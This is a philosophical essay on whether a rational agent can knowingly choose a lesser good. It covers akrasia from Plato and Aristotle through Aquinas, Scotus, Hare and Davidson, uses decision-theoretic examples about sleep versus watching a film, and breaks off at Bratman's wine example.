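# Can a rational agent knowingly choose a lesser good? Weakness of will, dominated options and expected-utility theory

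## What would count as knowingly choosing a lesser good?

Weakness of will, or akrasia, is acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgment. For example, someone concludes that it would be better to go to bed but stays up anyway, without being compelled to or changing their mind. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates holds that nobody ever does this. Most philosophers now accept that people do, but they disagree about how it happens and what, if anything, is wrong with it. The question also matters to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. In its standard model, an agent ranks the available options and takes the highest-ranked one, so it isn't obvious how the agent could take the second option while still ranking it second.

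Many choices that people loosely describe as choosing the worse thing are not puzzling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) opens with three cases. Julie knowingly picks the more expensive of two options, perhaps a week in Paris over a week in Peoria, Illinois. Jimmy picks chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal, though he judges the cereal healthier. Their choices are worse in one respect, price or health, but they think them better overall. Joseph, however, does one thing although he is convinced that another would be better, all things considered. Most people first doubt this description, since he may only mean that other people would call the rejected option better.

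Philosophers call that overall verdict the agent's better judgment, meaning a judgment about which option is better. The judgment itself may be a bad one. Even if Joseph weighed things badly and the option he took was the wiser one, he still acted against his better judgment.

### The conditions, and what they exclude

Nearly everyone starts from the definition in Donald Davidson's 1970 paper *How is weakness of the will possible?* An agent acts akratically in doing *b* if and only if the agent does *b* intentionally, believes that some alternative *a* is open, and judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better. Philosophers usually add that the action must be free and that the agent must hold the judgment at the moment of acting. Christine Tappolet's encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will* uses Alfred Mele's name for action that meets all these conditions, "strict akratic action",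 and locates the philosophical puzzle there, since nobody doubts that people reason badly or break resolutions they should have kept.

The word "intentionally" rules out accidents and some kinds of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* describe a parent who thinks it best to leave the light off while checking on a sleeping baby, then sneezes so violently that an arm flies up and hits the switch. They also repeat Davidson's example of a man who thinks it best not to send a valentine to Margery Morningstar but sends one to Margery Eveningstar, unaware that she is the same woman, and so does not intentionally send one to Morningstar. The definition also excludes ignorance of the options' merits, since a person who has never realised that sleep would be better has no judgment to act against.

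Compulsion is harder to rule out. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who denied that strict akratic action occurs, pointed to Medea in Greek myth as someone psychologically unable to resist her passions. If he is right about her, she does not act freely. J. L. Austin's reply to this line of thought, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a college dinner where the ice cream is divided into one segment per diner. Austin is tempted to take two and does, without snatching or gobbling. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. The example is persuasive about how giving in feels, but it is less clear that it settles whether the diner could have held back. Gary Watson argued in 1977 that weak and compulsive agents are equally unable to resist at the time, and that the weak agent is to blame for never having developed normal self-control. Michael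 Smith later argued instead that the weak agent has the capacity to bring desire into line with judgment but fails to use it, while the compulsive agent lacks that capacity. Tappolet notes that Smith's account does not explain why the weak agent fails to use it.

Akrasia requires the judgment and the action to coincide in time, so a change of mind does not count. Suppose someone decides at nine in the evening to be asleep by midnight, but at midnight finds a film more attractive, comes to think watching it would be better, and watches it. This is not akrasia, because the action fits the person's judgment at the time. Richard Holton thinks ordinary speakers would still call it weakness of will if the nine o'clock decision was a resolution meant to withstand this temptation and the person ought to have kept it. In Holton's sense, weakness of will is a failure to keep resolutions. It can occur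 together with akrasia, but a person who made no resolution at nine and turns on the film at midnight while thinking sleep would be better is akratic without breaking a resolution.

Lip service can also look like knowingly choosing a lesser good. People sometimes say "I really ought to be in bed" when they mean only that sensible people would be in bed. The encyclopedia article *Weakness of the Will* excludes such cases by requiring that the agent consciously believe another course would be best by their own values, rather than by a common standard they don't endorse.

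### Outweighed and dominated options

In the late-night choice, an agent can sleep, watch a good film or watch a dull film, and cares about two things, rest and enjoyment. Each option is scored on how much of each it provides.

| Option | Rest | Enjoyment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good film | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Dull film | 3 | 4 | 7 |

If the agent can add the scores, sleep is best. Sleep outweighs the good film, meaning that the film is worse overall but better in one respect the agent cares about. The dull film gives the same rest as the good film but less enjoyment, so the good film dominates it, meaning that the dull film is no better in any respect and worse in at least one. Sleep only outweighs the dull film, because the dull film is still more fun than sleeping.

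Whether sleep outweighs the good film depends on how much the agent cares about rest and enjoyment. If enjoyment counted double, the totals would be 12, 13 and 11, and the good film would come first. The dull film would still rank below the good one as long as enjoyment had some weight, because the two films tie on rest.

Adding up scores also relies on assumptions that may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes partial preferences, which rank options in a single respect, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered. When partial preferences don't conflict, as with the two films, combining them is easy because an option that is better in at least one respect and worse in none is better overall. When they conflict, as with sleep and the good film, adding up scores is one method among several, and it requires strong assumptions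 of independence. For example, an extra point of enjoyment must be worth the same to the agent whether rested or exhausted. Rest and enjoyment might also be incommensurable, with no common scale on which a larger amount of one includes everything the other offers and more. The total of 10 would then be meaningless. The agent could still judge sleep better, since people often weigh considerations without a common unit, or might be unable to rank the two. In either case, the good film would still dominate the dull one.

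An agent can act against better judgment by judging sleep best but watching the good film, or by judging the good film better than the dull one but watching the dull one. Nearly all the standard examples in the literature, such as an extra glass of wine or a second helping of dessert, are of the first kind, in which the chosen good is outweighed.

### Desire, preference and utility

A desire is a state of mind with a characteristic set of effects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, for example, Nora desires tea, so she tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps thinking about it until she has a cup. A person can desire both sleep and the film without any confusion. A preference, by contrast, ranks one option above another.

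There is disagreement about what a preference is, and it matters for akrasia. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Daniel Hausman (2012) distinguishes several everyday senses of preferring one thing to another: enjoying it more, judging it better (in some respect or in every relevant respect), or simply choosing it. The agent who judges sleep best but watches the good film prefers the film in the senses of enjoyment and choice, but prefers sleep in the sense of total evaluation. Hausman favours total evaluation as the meaning for economics and holds that total rankings determine choices "unless there is a blunder in execution". Akrasia puts some pressure on that claim, because it is odd to call deliberately watching a whole film a blunder in execution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that most philosophers and decision theorists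 also treat preference as a judgment that explains choice. Many economists have instead worked with revealed preference, which defines what agents prefer by what they choose.

Utility is a number that measures preference, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When an agent is unsure what an option will lead to, the standard theory ranks options by expected utility. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the formula in this form:

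$$EU(A) = \sum_{j} p(S_j)\, u(O_j)$$

Here $S_j$ is a possible state of the world, $p(S_j)$ its probability, and $u(O_j)$ the utility of the outcome that act $A$ would have in that state. The agent multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the rule to a walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. With utilities of 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes keep their ranking, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

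When outcomes are uncertain, decision theorists also say that one act dominates another, usually meaning that it has a better outcome in every state of the world. Neither of the walker's acts dominates the other in that sense, since the umbrella helps in rain but is a nuisance in sunshine. The dull film is worse than the good one across the respects that the agent cares about, rather than across states of the world.

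Uncertainty can make a sensible choice look akratic. Suppose the film totals are utilities, which assumes that the gaps between them reflect how strongly the agent prefers one option to another. If the agent is certain what each option will bring, maximising expected utility means choosing the option with the highest utility, which is sleep, with a utility of 10. But suppose the agent has been sleeping badly and expects a 40 per cent chance of lying awake, an outcome with utility 2. Going to bed then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, less than the good film's 8. An agent who watches the film for this reason judges it the better option under the circumstances, and is in Julie's position rather than Joseph's.

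### Three claims in conflict

Three claims about agents who act freely and intentionally each sound right:

1. They choose what they most prefer among the options they believe open to them.
2. They most prefer what they judge best.
3. They sometimes choose what they judge worse.

The first two claims together imply that agents always choose what they judge best, and the third denies it. If the agent judges sleep best, then by the second claim the agent most prefers sleep, and by the first claim the agent goes to bed if free to do so. Yet the agent is watching the film. Any two of the claims are consistent, so giving up any one removes the contradiction. Davidson's own version, set out in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is phrased in terms of wanting one thing more than another. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980), a paper in the journal *Mind*, finds each of his three propositions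 persuasive but rejects the second. Socrates and Hare reject the third. Davidson thought he could keep all three by looking more closely at the judgment involved.

Part of the conflict comes from the word "prefer". If preferring is choosing, the first claim is true by definition, and every akratic act is a counterexample to the second. If preferring is judging better overall, the second claim is true by definition, and every akratic act is a counterexample to the first. Choosing a definition therefore settles which of these claims is false but doesn't remove the conflict, because the third claim does not mention preference. Decision theory, as a theory of rationality, also needs only a weaker claim than the first. Wedgwood states it in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* as the claim that a *rational* agent chooses an option only if the agent prefers no other option they believe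 is available. An akratic film-watcher is not a counterexample to that claim, provided the film-watcher can count as irrational under the theory.

This raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether an agent can make such a choice with every condition met and no hidden compulsion or change of mind. The second is whether an agent can make it for a reason. There is an obvious reason to watch the good film, since it is more fun than sleeping. Davidson thought that an akratic agent has a reason of this kind for the action but no reason for doing it rather than the alternative. With the dull film, even a reason for the action is in doubt, because the film is only mildly entertaining and the good film is more so.

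The remaining question is whether the choice can be rational. Davidson said it cannot, because the agent acts against what they take to be the balance of reasons. Robert Audi, Alison McIntyre and Nomi Arpaly have each argued that it sometimes can, because the better judgment may itself be mistaken. Suppose the agent rates sleep so highly only because of a childhood rule about early nights, and has nothing to get up for in the morning. On these three philosophers' view, watching the good film may be reasonable, even if the agent believes throughout that going to bed would have been better.

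## Why have philosophers thought it impossible?

The best-known argument that nobody knowingly takes the worse option comes near the end of Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates tells Protagoras, a professional teacher of virtue, that most people think passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. They say that they often know what is best and could do it, but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates and Protagoras both reject this, and Socrates sets out to show that the popular explanation makes no sense.

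### Overcome by the good

Socrates begins by asking why people call some pleasures bad. They object to too much food, drink or sex because of the disease and poverty that follow, which are painful and take away other pleasures, and not because of the pleasure at the time. They also call physical training, military service and painful medical treatment good, because of the health, security and wealth that come later. Socrates challenges them to name any standard of good and bad other than pleasure and pain in the long run, and Protagoras agrees that they couldn't. So pleasure is the good and pain is the bad, a view philosophers call hedonism.

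If "pleasure" and "the good" name the same thing, either term can replace the other. In the popular account, a man does something he knows is bad and could avoid, because pleasure overcomes him. After the replacement, he does what he knows is bad because the good overcomes him. Socrates imagines a questioner who laughs at this and asks whether the good in the act was worth the bad. It can't have been, or the man would have made no mistake. If good and bad can be compared only by quantity, the good must have been smaller than the bad. Being overcome by pleasure then means accepting a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.

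Scholars disagree about what makes the popular story ridiculous. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, finds a self-contradiction. The good can overcome the man only if the act contains more good than bad, but he has made a mistake only if it contains more bad than good. Gerasimos Santas and Gregory Vlastos, whose readings Wolfsdorf rejects, think Socrates has a psychological impossibility in mind. For Santas, the story conflicts with the principle that people always seek the most pleasure they can get. For Vlastos, the absurdity is that someone would knowingly choose the smaller of two goods.

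Wolfsdorf's reading fits the order of the text, because the questioner's remarks about worth come right after the laughter. But it makes the argument rather weak, since "overcome" need not mean "outweigh". Most people would presumably say that a small pleasure close at hand can influence a person more than its size warrants. To rule that out, Socrates needs a premise about what moves people, and Santas and Vlastos each supply one.

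Socrates considers the objection that immediate pleasure is very different from pleasure or pain later on. He replies that they can differ only in amount, so a person should weigh them all, near and far, and take the side with more pleasure. But he thinks the same pleasure or pain seems larger when it is near, just as an object looks larger close up. An art of measurement would correct for the distance and so, he says, save people's lives.

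The choice between sleep and the good film illustrates this, if rest and enjoyment are both amounts of pleasure and the agent feels the benefit of rest only tomorrow. Sleep gives 2 tonight and 8 tomorrow, for a total of 10. The film gives 5 tonight and 3 tomorrow, for a total of 8. Suppose tomorrow's pleasures look half their true size. Sleep then seems worth 2 + 4 = 6 and the film 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so the agent watches the film. This isn't akrasia, because the agent judges the film better when choosing it.

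Plato's Socrates concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance. He then adds that no one who knows *or merely thinks* that a better action is possible will carry on with the worse one if free to do the better. He says it is not in human nature to pursue what one thinks bad in preference to the good.

### The argument without hedonism

It isn't clear that Socrates is a hedonist. Justin Clark notes that commentators have wondered whether he only borrows the view from the people he is arguing against. This matters less if his argument doesn't depend on hedonism. Pasnau (2021), in *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, claims that the argument's force comes from the homogeneity of value, meaning that all good things are good in the same way and differ only in amount. Pleasure is one candidate for this uniform good, and any other would support the argument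 equally well.

Pasnau adds that the argument applies only to agents who can see that value is uniform. Someone who sees rest and fun as different kinds of good can still act akratically, even if they are really the same kind. So on Pasnau's reading, the *Protagoras* contains no argument against akrasia in general, although Socrates' closing words sound like one.

Pasnau also finds a shorter argument earlier in the dialogue that does not rely on hedonism. Socrates and Protagoras agree that knowledge is too fine a thing to be overcome by pleasure. On this view, knowledge is an ideal that includes acting on what one knows. The Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) similarly held that people who "know" but do not act do not yet know. This may be a good way to think about wisdom, but it does not rule out ordinary akrasia. To be akratic, the person on the sofa at midnight needs only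 to judge that sleep would be better, which does not require wisdom.

If value isn't uniform, the film offers something that sleep doesn't, so choosing it is no longer just accepting less of the same thing. (Whether akrasia requires such a difference is a separate question.) Even uniform value may not be enough for Socrates's argument. He says that the art of measurement would make misleading appearances powerless, but a line in an optical illusion can still look longer after someone has measured it. Similarly, a near pleasure might still look larger and attract the agent more strongly after the agent has correctly worked out its size. Socrates therefore also needs the claim that people's motivation follows their measurements, which is very close to the claim that people most prefer whatever they judge best.

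### Aristotle on knowledge that is not in use

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts". The incontinent man (the usual translation of Aristotle's word for someone who acts akratically) does not think that he ought to give in before temptation arrives. If he then acts from ignorance, Aristotle asks what sort of ignorance it is. He also rejects the compromise that people can act against opinion but never against knowledge, because some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know.

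Aristotle's own answer, in the third chapter, relies on the practical syllogism, a piece of reasoning that ends in action. One premise is universal, such as "everything sweet ought to be tasted", and the other is about the thing at hand, such as "this is sweet". Just as a person who puts together premises about what to believe accepts the conclusion, a person who puts together premises about what to do acts at once, if able to and if nothing interferes. This makes it hard to explain how someone could have both premises fully in mind and still not act, so Aristotle looks for something missing from what the person has in mind.

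Aristotle starts from the fact that people can have knowledge without using it. A doctor still knows medicine while thinking about lunch. Similarly, someone might use the universal premise but not the particular one, knowing that dry food is good for people without taking in that *this* food is dry. Passion can also put people in a state like sleep, madness or drunkenness, in which they have their knowledge in an even weaker sense. They may still say the right things, but Aristotle compares them to drunks reciting the verses of Empedocles, beginners repeating the phrases of a science they have not yet learned, and actors on a stage.

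Aristotle then describes the conflict. Someone accepts a universal rule against tasting something, but also thinks that everything sweet is pleasant and that this is sweet. The thought that this is sweet is active, and the person also has an appetite, which can move the body. The person acts under the influence of a true opinion. "Sweet things are pleasant" doesn't contradict the rule, so the conflict is between the rule and the appetite. For example, a man who has a rule against starting films after midnight might think only about how good this one is and not notice that it is ten past twelve.

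Aristotle admits that this brings him back near Socrates. He says that passion overcomes only perceptual knowledge of the particular case, not knowledge in the full sense. His account covers many everyday lapses, but many of the people who lapse in this way aren't akratic by Davidson's definition, because when they act they don't really judge the alternative better. Austin's diner, who calmly helps himself to a second segment of ice cream, doesn't seem much like Aristotle's drunk reciting poetry. And in chapter 7 of the same book, Aristotle describes weak people who deliberate and reach a conclusion but fail, because of emotion, to stand by it, and it is hard to see which premise they don't fully know.

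### The fallen angels

Aristotle always explains wrongdoing by passion, ignorance or a bad upbringing. Medieval Christian theologians believed that some angels had done wrong with none of these excuses. Hoffmann's *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* recounts the story as most theologians knew it from Peter Lombard's twelfth-century textbook, the *Sentences*. God created all the angels good. With their first free choice, some turned to God, while Lucifer sinned through pride, wanting to be God's equal, and others joined him.

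Whether this happened was a matter of faith, but its possibility was a philosophical problem. Hoffmann compares the role of this case to that of a modern thought experiment, because it leaves only intellect and will to explain the choice. He uses "clear-eyed evildoing" to mean doing evil while fully aware that it is evil and that it harms oneself.

Anselm of Canterbury approached the problem by imagining God building an angel in stages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Free Will* explains that Anselm first gives the angel only a will for happiness. The angel isn't free, because it can't help willing happiness. An angel with only a will for justice would be no freer. If it has both, it can follow either one, so it wills freely. Later writers called these two inclinations the affection for the advantageous and the affection for justice. A fallen angel pursued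 its own happiness at the expense of justice.

On this account the angel chooses a good, or at least an apparent one. Anselm thought that true happiness and justice never conflict, so the angel gained only apparent happiness. The encyclopedia's human parallel is a student tempted to spend her scholarship on a car when the degree would make her happier. But the angels who stayed loyal had the same two affections. When the student in Anselm's dialogue asks why this angel abandoned justice, the teacher answers that he did so only because he willed to.

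In the *Summa theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas argues that people can sin by choosing something bad, which always involves some error, or by choosing something good without regard to the rule that applies to it. His example of the second is someone who prays but ignores the order of prayer that the Church has laid down. The rebel angel sinned in the same way, because it wanted happiness, which is a real good, but wanted to reach it by its own power instead of receiving it from God. It knew the rule but did not consider it. In *On Evil*, Aquinas compares this to a carpenter who cuts a piece of wood without using a ruler. Carpenters don't have to hold a ruler all day, so the fault lies only in cutting without one. Aquinas thinks the omission needs no cause beyond the freedom of the will.

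This explains how an agent with perfect knowledge could go wrong, but the angel doesn't quite knowingly choose the worse, because it doesn't compare the two options, see that one is better and take the other. The account also leaves the inattention unexplained. Hoffmann finds that every medieval thinker he studies accepted, at least implicitly, that thought can explain a free choice only up to a point. Most still held that something goes wrong with a sinner's thinking, so they did not allow for clear-eyed evildoing.

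### Intellectualists and voluntarists

Historians call philosophers who explain free action mainly by the intellect intellectualists, and those who explain it mainly by the will voluntarists. Aquinas is the usual example of an intellectualist, and John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308, of a voluntarist. Both thought that the will can choose only among options that the intellect has presented to it, and that nobody can will misery for its own sake. They disagreed about whether a person whose intellect has judged one option the best thing to do now can, with that judgment still in place, will something else or nothing at all.

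On the intellectualist reading of Aquinas, a rational agent cannot knowingly choose a lesser good. Bowlin (1998), in *Psychology and Theodicy in Aquinas*, illustrates this with a traveller planning to cross the sea. If three ships seem equally seaworthy, the traveller can choose any of them. But if the traveller judges one ship to be best, all things considered, the traveller necessarily chooses it.

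Freedom must enter earlier, while the person is still judging. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* points to a passage of the *Summa* (I-II, question 13, article 6) in which Aquinas says that reason can consider any particular good either for what is good in it or for what it lacks. Perfect happiness is the only exception, because it lacks nothing. So a person deciding how to spend the evening can dwell on how restful sleep is or on how boring it is to lie in bed, and can judge for or against going to bed. In the same article, Aquinas answers the objection that nobody could choose either of two equally good things. He says that a person can still notice some respect in which one of them is superior and then incline towards it.

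Someone can therefore choose what a fuller comparison would show to be the lesser good, but at the moment of choice it looks better to them. Aquinas says much the same about people who do wrong deliberately (I-II, question 78). They know that what they are doing is bad, but they don't know, in the sense that matters, that this good is not worth this evil.

Scotus thought that such a view left no room for freedom. People can't choose what to believe about what is in front of them. Someone who looks at a table in good light can't help believing it is there. If the world fixes people's judgments and their judgments fix their choices, then the world fixes their choices. In 1277 the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, had already condemned 219 philosophical propositions, including one that the will necessarily follows what reason has firmly decided. *Scotus's Analysis of the Structure of the Will*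 (Koszkało, 2023) describes Scotus's theory as partly a response to this condemnation.

Scotus holds that the will determines itself and can reject what reason recommends. Koszkało distinguishes three responses the will can make to an option: willing it, willing against it, and declining to will either way. According to Scotus, even happiness doesn't compel the will, because people can fail to will it, though they can't will against it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a student who knows that she ought to get up and study but stays on the couch because she is comfortable. Scotus can accept that she knows this. He can also say, using Anselm's two affections, that the rebel angel saw clearly what justice required and wanted its own advantage more than justice allowed.

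Aquinas can always give the agent's reason for choosing one thing over another, but he has trouble explaining how the student could stay on the couch against her judgment. Scotus can allow for her choice, but his only explanation of why she stayed, when she could equally have followed her judgment, is that she willed to. Her comfort explains why staying appealed to her but not why she stayed, since staying would have appealed to her just as much if she had got up. Aquinas may also have been less thoroughly intellectualist than this contrast suggests. Bowlin argues that Aquinas used an intellectualist psychology for ordinary human action and a voluntarist one for Adam's first sin, and never tried to combine them.

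John Buridan, who taught in Paris in the fourteenth century, took a middle position. He held that as long as the intellect presents one option as clearly better, the will cannot choose the worse one. But the will can defer the choice so that the intellect can reconsider, provided that deferring also seems good in some way. On this view, someone who judges sleep clearly better than watching a film can't choose the film, but can put off going to bed while thinking it over. If the television is already on, they may end up watching the film while they deliberate.

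### The guise of the good

Aquinas and Scotus both assumed that whatever people will, they will because it seems good to them in some way. Philosophers now call this the guise of the good. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, traces it back at least to Plato's early dialogues and gives the main argument for it, which is that we explain an intentional action by showing what good the agent saw in it, and without that the action makes no sense. The standard illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what it is for, he says he just wants it. Unless he can say what is desirable about having the mud, it is hard to take him seriously.

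It is easy to run this thesis together with a stronger one:

- **Guise of the good:** if agents intentionally do something, they see it as good in some way.
- **Comparative claim:** if agents intentionally do one thing when they could have done another, they do not judge the other better.

Only the comparative claim rules out akrasia. The person who judges sleep best but watches the good film sees the film as fun, which is a way of being good. This is consistent with the guise of the good, since a lesser good is still a good. So is watching the dull film, as long as the agent finds it mildly entertaining. Socrates' closing principle, that nobody pursues what they think worse when they are free to do better, is a version of the comparative claim. A philosopher can therefore accept the guise of the good and still think Socrates was wrong.

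Critics have also attacked the weaker thesis. In a 1979 paper, Michael Stocker described people in a foul or desperate mood who want to destroy something they care about, and who seem drawn to the act because it is bad. He also described depressed or listless people who see that certain things would be good to do but have no desire to do them. These last cases count against a more radical version of the guise of the good, on which every judgment that something is good brings some motivation with it. They don't count against the version stated above, which requires people to see some good in what they pursue but not to pursue every good they see.

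David Velleman's 1992 paper argued that perverse agents such as Satan are coherent, even though they desire things because they are bad. He also pointed out that small children have desires before they have any concept of the good. In *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, Jennifer Hawkins adds the case of Frances, a young badger in a children's book, who likes to eat her lunch so that she finishes her sandwich, pickle and chocolate bar at the same time. Hawkins thinks it natural to say that Frances sees something good in this ritual, even though it would be silly to say she believes it has worth.

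Tenenbaum replies that desiring something is more like having it look good than like believing that it is good. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look different even to people who have measured them. In an example of Gary Watson's, a losing squash player has an urge to hit his opponent with the racket. He may similarly feel the appeal of doing it while believing that there is nothing good about it. Tenenbaum also suggests that small children can desire things without having the concept of the good. Desire could aim at the good in the same way that belief aims at truth even in someone who never thinks about truth.

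This reply is convincing for the squash player but less satisfying for Stocker's destructive mood. A defender can always say that the person must see *something* good in the destruction, perhaps a feeling of power. Yao (2017), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, objects that this makes the thesis too easy to satisfy. If the thesis places no limits on what can look good to someone, it can't explain why the man who wants the saucer of mud is so baffling. Yao proposes instead that people can desire only what human beings find naturally attractive. This includes many things that don't seem good to the person who wants them, but excludes the saucer of mud.

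Velleman also argues, more generally, that an action is full-blooded because the agent consciously controls it, whether or not the agent is aiming at anything good. Tenenbaum answers that people who act for bad reasons are as much in control as anyone else, so Velleman's theory doesn't explain what is wrong with acting for bad reasons. The fault is easy to identify if action aims at the good. But Tenenbaum concedes that the examples alone have produced a stalemate.

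The comparative claim needs a separate defence, and the best one Tenenbaum can offer is limited. In favour of Davidson's principle that people who judge one thing better than another also want it more, he notes that "she thought it was better" normally fully explains a choice, without anyone needing to add that she also wanted it. This suggests that such judgments have some motivating power of their own, but it doesn't show that they have more than anything else does. On this argument, a person who judges it best to go to bed will normally have some desire to do so, but may still want to watch the film more.

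## How can someone act against a judgment they still hold?

R. M. Hare thought judging and acting were too closely connected for akrasia to be possible. In his view, nobody who sincerely thinks they ought to go to bed now, and is able to, stays up. He argued from a premise few people would dispute, that the function of judgments about what one ought to do is to guide conduct.

### Hare and the command to oneself

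The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Hare's argument step by step. For the late-night choice, it runs as follows:

1. The function of a judgment such as "I ought to go to bed" is to guide conduct.
2. A judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
3. No description of the world answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me go to bed."
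4. So "I ought to go to bed" entails "Let me go to bed", and anyone who assents to the judgment must assent to the command.
5. Sincerely assenting to a command to oneself means carrying it out, if now is the time and one is physically and psychologically able.

Hare thinks it is true by definition that people do what they think they ought to do when they can. On his view, a person who could go to bed but stays up doesn't really think they ought to go to bed. Hare's claim is stronger than the claim that people's actions are good evidence of their judgments.

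Hare explains away apparent counterexamples as either compulsion, like Medea's, or lip service, in which people use "ought" in what he calls an inverted-commas sense. Austin's diner seems to fit neither description. He takes a second segment of ice cream calmly, with no sign of compulsion, and the principles he goes against may be his own. Hare could still insist that the diner doesn't really hold those principles, but his only ground for saying so would be his own argument. The last step of that argument is open to doubt, because people seem able to accept a command, even one they give themselves, and then not carry it out.

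Hare replies that the alternative is worse. If judgments about what is best had no special connection with action, it would be no odder to think one action best and do another than to think one stone the roundest nearby and pick up another. Internalism is the view that such judgments are necessarily connected with motivation, and externalism denies this. Hare holds an extreme form of internalism, on which this motivation always outweighs any other. Michael Bratman finds the opposite extreme just as hard to accept. On that view, he says, deliberating about what would be best has no closer connection with action than deliberating about what would be chic, which matters only to people who care about being chic.

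### Davidson's two principles

Donald Davidson wanted to avoid both extremes. In *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), he argues that the puzzle doesn't depend on what "ought" or "better" means. Someone might think that "better" just means "produces more pleasure" and still hold that people always want most what they judge better in that sense. The same difficulty would then arise. Davidson traces it to the first two of the three conflicting claims, which he states in terms of wanting. In slightly simplified form, they are:

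- **P1:** If people want to do one thing more than another and believe they are free to do either, they will do the first if they intentionally do either.
- **P2:** If people judge it better to do one thing than another, they want to do it more.

He wants to keep both, although he thinks it "absolutely certain" that people sometimes act against their better judgment.

P2 seems to be the principle to reject, since people often think they ought to do things they don't want to do. Davidson suspects this objection relies on a narrow sense of "want" that covers only what is pleasant or self-interested. He admits he can't prove this, but says a version of the problem will arise for any word that could convincingly replace "want" in both principles.

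He also warns against picturing akrasia as pleasure defeating duty. In his example, a man has just settled into bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, missing one night will hardly matter, and getting up might spoil his sleep. He judges that it would be better to stay in bed, but his feeling that he ought to brush is too strong, and he gets up. This meets every condition for akrasia even though he judged the comfortable option better, so a theory on which appetite always overpowers reason would not cover it.

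### Where the akratic agent stops

Davidson's solution starts with ordinary conflicts between reasons, which strong-willed people have too. In the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, each side of a conflict has its own practical syllogism. Suppose one syllogism begins with "restful things are better" and concludes that sleep is better than the film, while the other begins with "enjoyable things are better" and concludes that the film is better than sleep. An agent who accepted all the premises would have to accept a contradiction, but people can see reasons for both options without contradicting themselves.

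Davidson compares reasons for action with evidence about the weather. A falling barometer makes rain almost certain, and a red sky at night makes a dry day almost certain. If both occur on the same evening, it would be a mistake to conclude that it will almost certainly rain and almost certainly stay dry. One can accept that the barometer reading *supports* the prediction of rain without yet predicting anything. Davidson thinks a judgment about a single reason for action works the same way. It has the form "in light of *r*, *a* is prima facie better than *b*", where "prima facie" means roughly "as far as this reason goes". He writes it as *pf*(*a* is better than *b*, *r*).

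For the late-night choice, deliberation would go like this:

1. *pf*(the film is better than sleep, the film is more fun)
2. *pf*(sleep is better than the film, sleep is more restful)
3. *pf*(sleep is better than the film, *e*), where *e* is everything the agent considers relevant
4. Sleep is better than the film.

Lines 1 and 2 are compatible because each is about a different reason. Line 3 is the all-things-considered judgment, which Davidson identifies with the agent's better judgment. It doesn't follow logically from the lines above it, and he knows of no general formula for reaching it, so the agent has to weigh the reasons. Philosophers call line 4 an all-out judgment because it no longer depends on any stated reasons. Davidson applies P1 and P2 only to all-out judgments.

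The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between the last two lines with the detective Hercule Poirot. He might judge that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty, because he wants more evidence first.

An akratic agent reaches line 3 but not line 4. Instead, the agent judges all-out that the film is better than sleep, and watches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes point out that this is clearer in Davidson's 1978 essay "Intending", which identifies intentions with all-out judgments. If the agent intends to watch the film, they must have judged it better all-out. P1 and P2 both hold. The agent's two judgments don't contradict each other, because one is about which option the reasons support and the other is simply about which option is better.

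It still seems strange that someone would think all their reasons favour sleep and then judge the film better. Davidson replies that beliefs and desires can cause a judgment without being reasons for it, so everything the agent believes and values may support sleep and still cause the agent to reject it. A psychologist might explain this by self-deception or a failure of imagination. But the agent has no reason for letting the film's fun outweigh the better reason to sleep, and so finds in this behaviour what Davidson calls "something essentially surd", meaning that it makes no sense.

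Davidson says the agent violates a principle of rationality rather than of logic. Under his principle of continence, people should "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". He models it on Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel's rule that people should believe the hypothesis that all their available evidence supports. An agent who judges that everything relevant favours sleep therefore has sufficient grounds to judge sleep better and go to bed.

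### Sam's bottle of wine

Bratman objected in 1979 with an example. Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he needs to get up early with a clear head. A friend tells Sam that his reasons for abstaining are clearly stronger than his reasons for drinking, and asks how he can have thought it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid enough to think that: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

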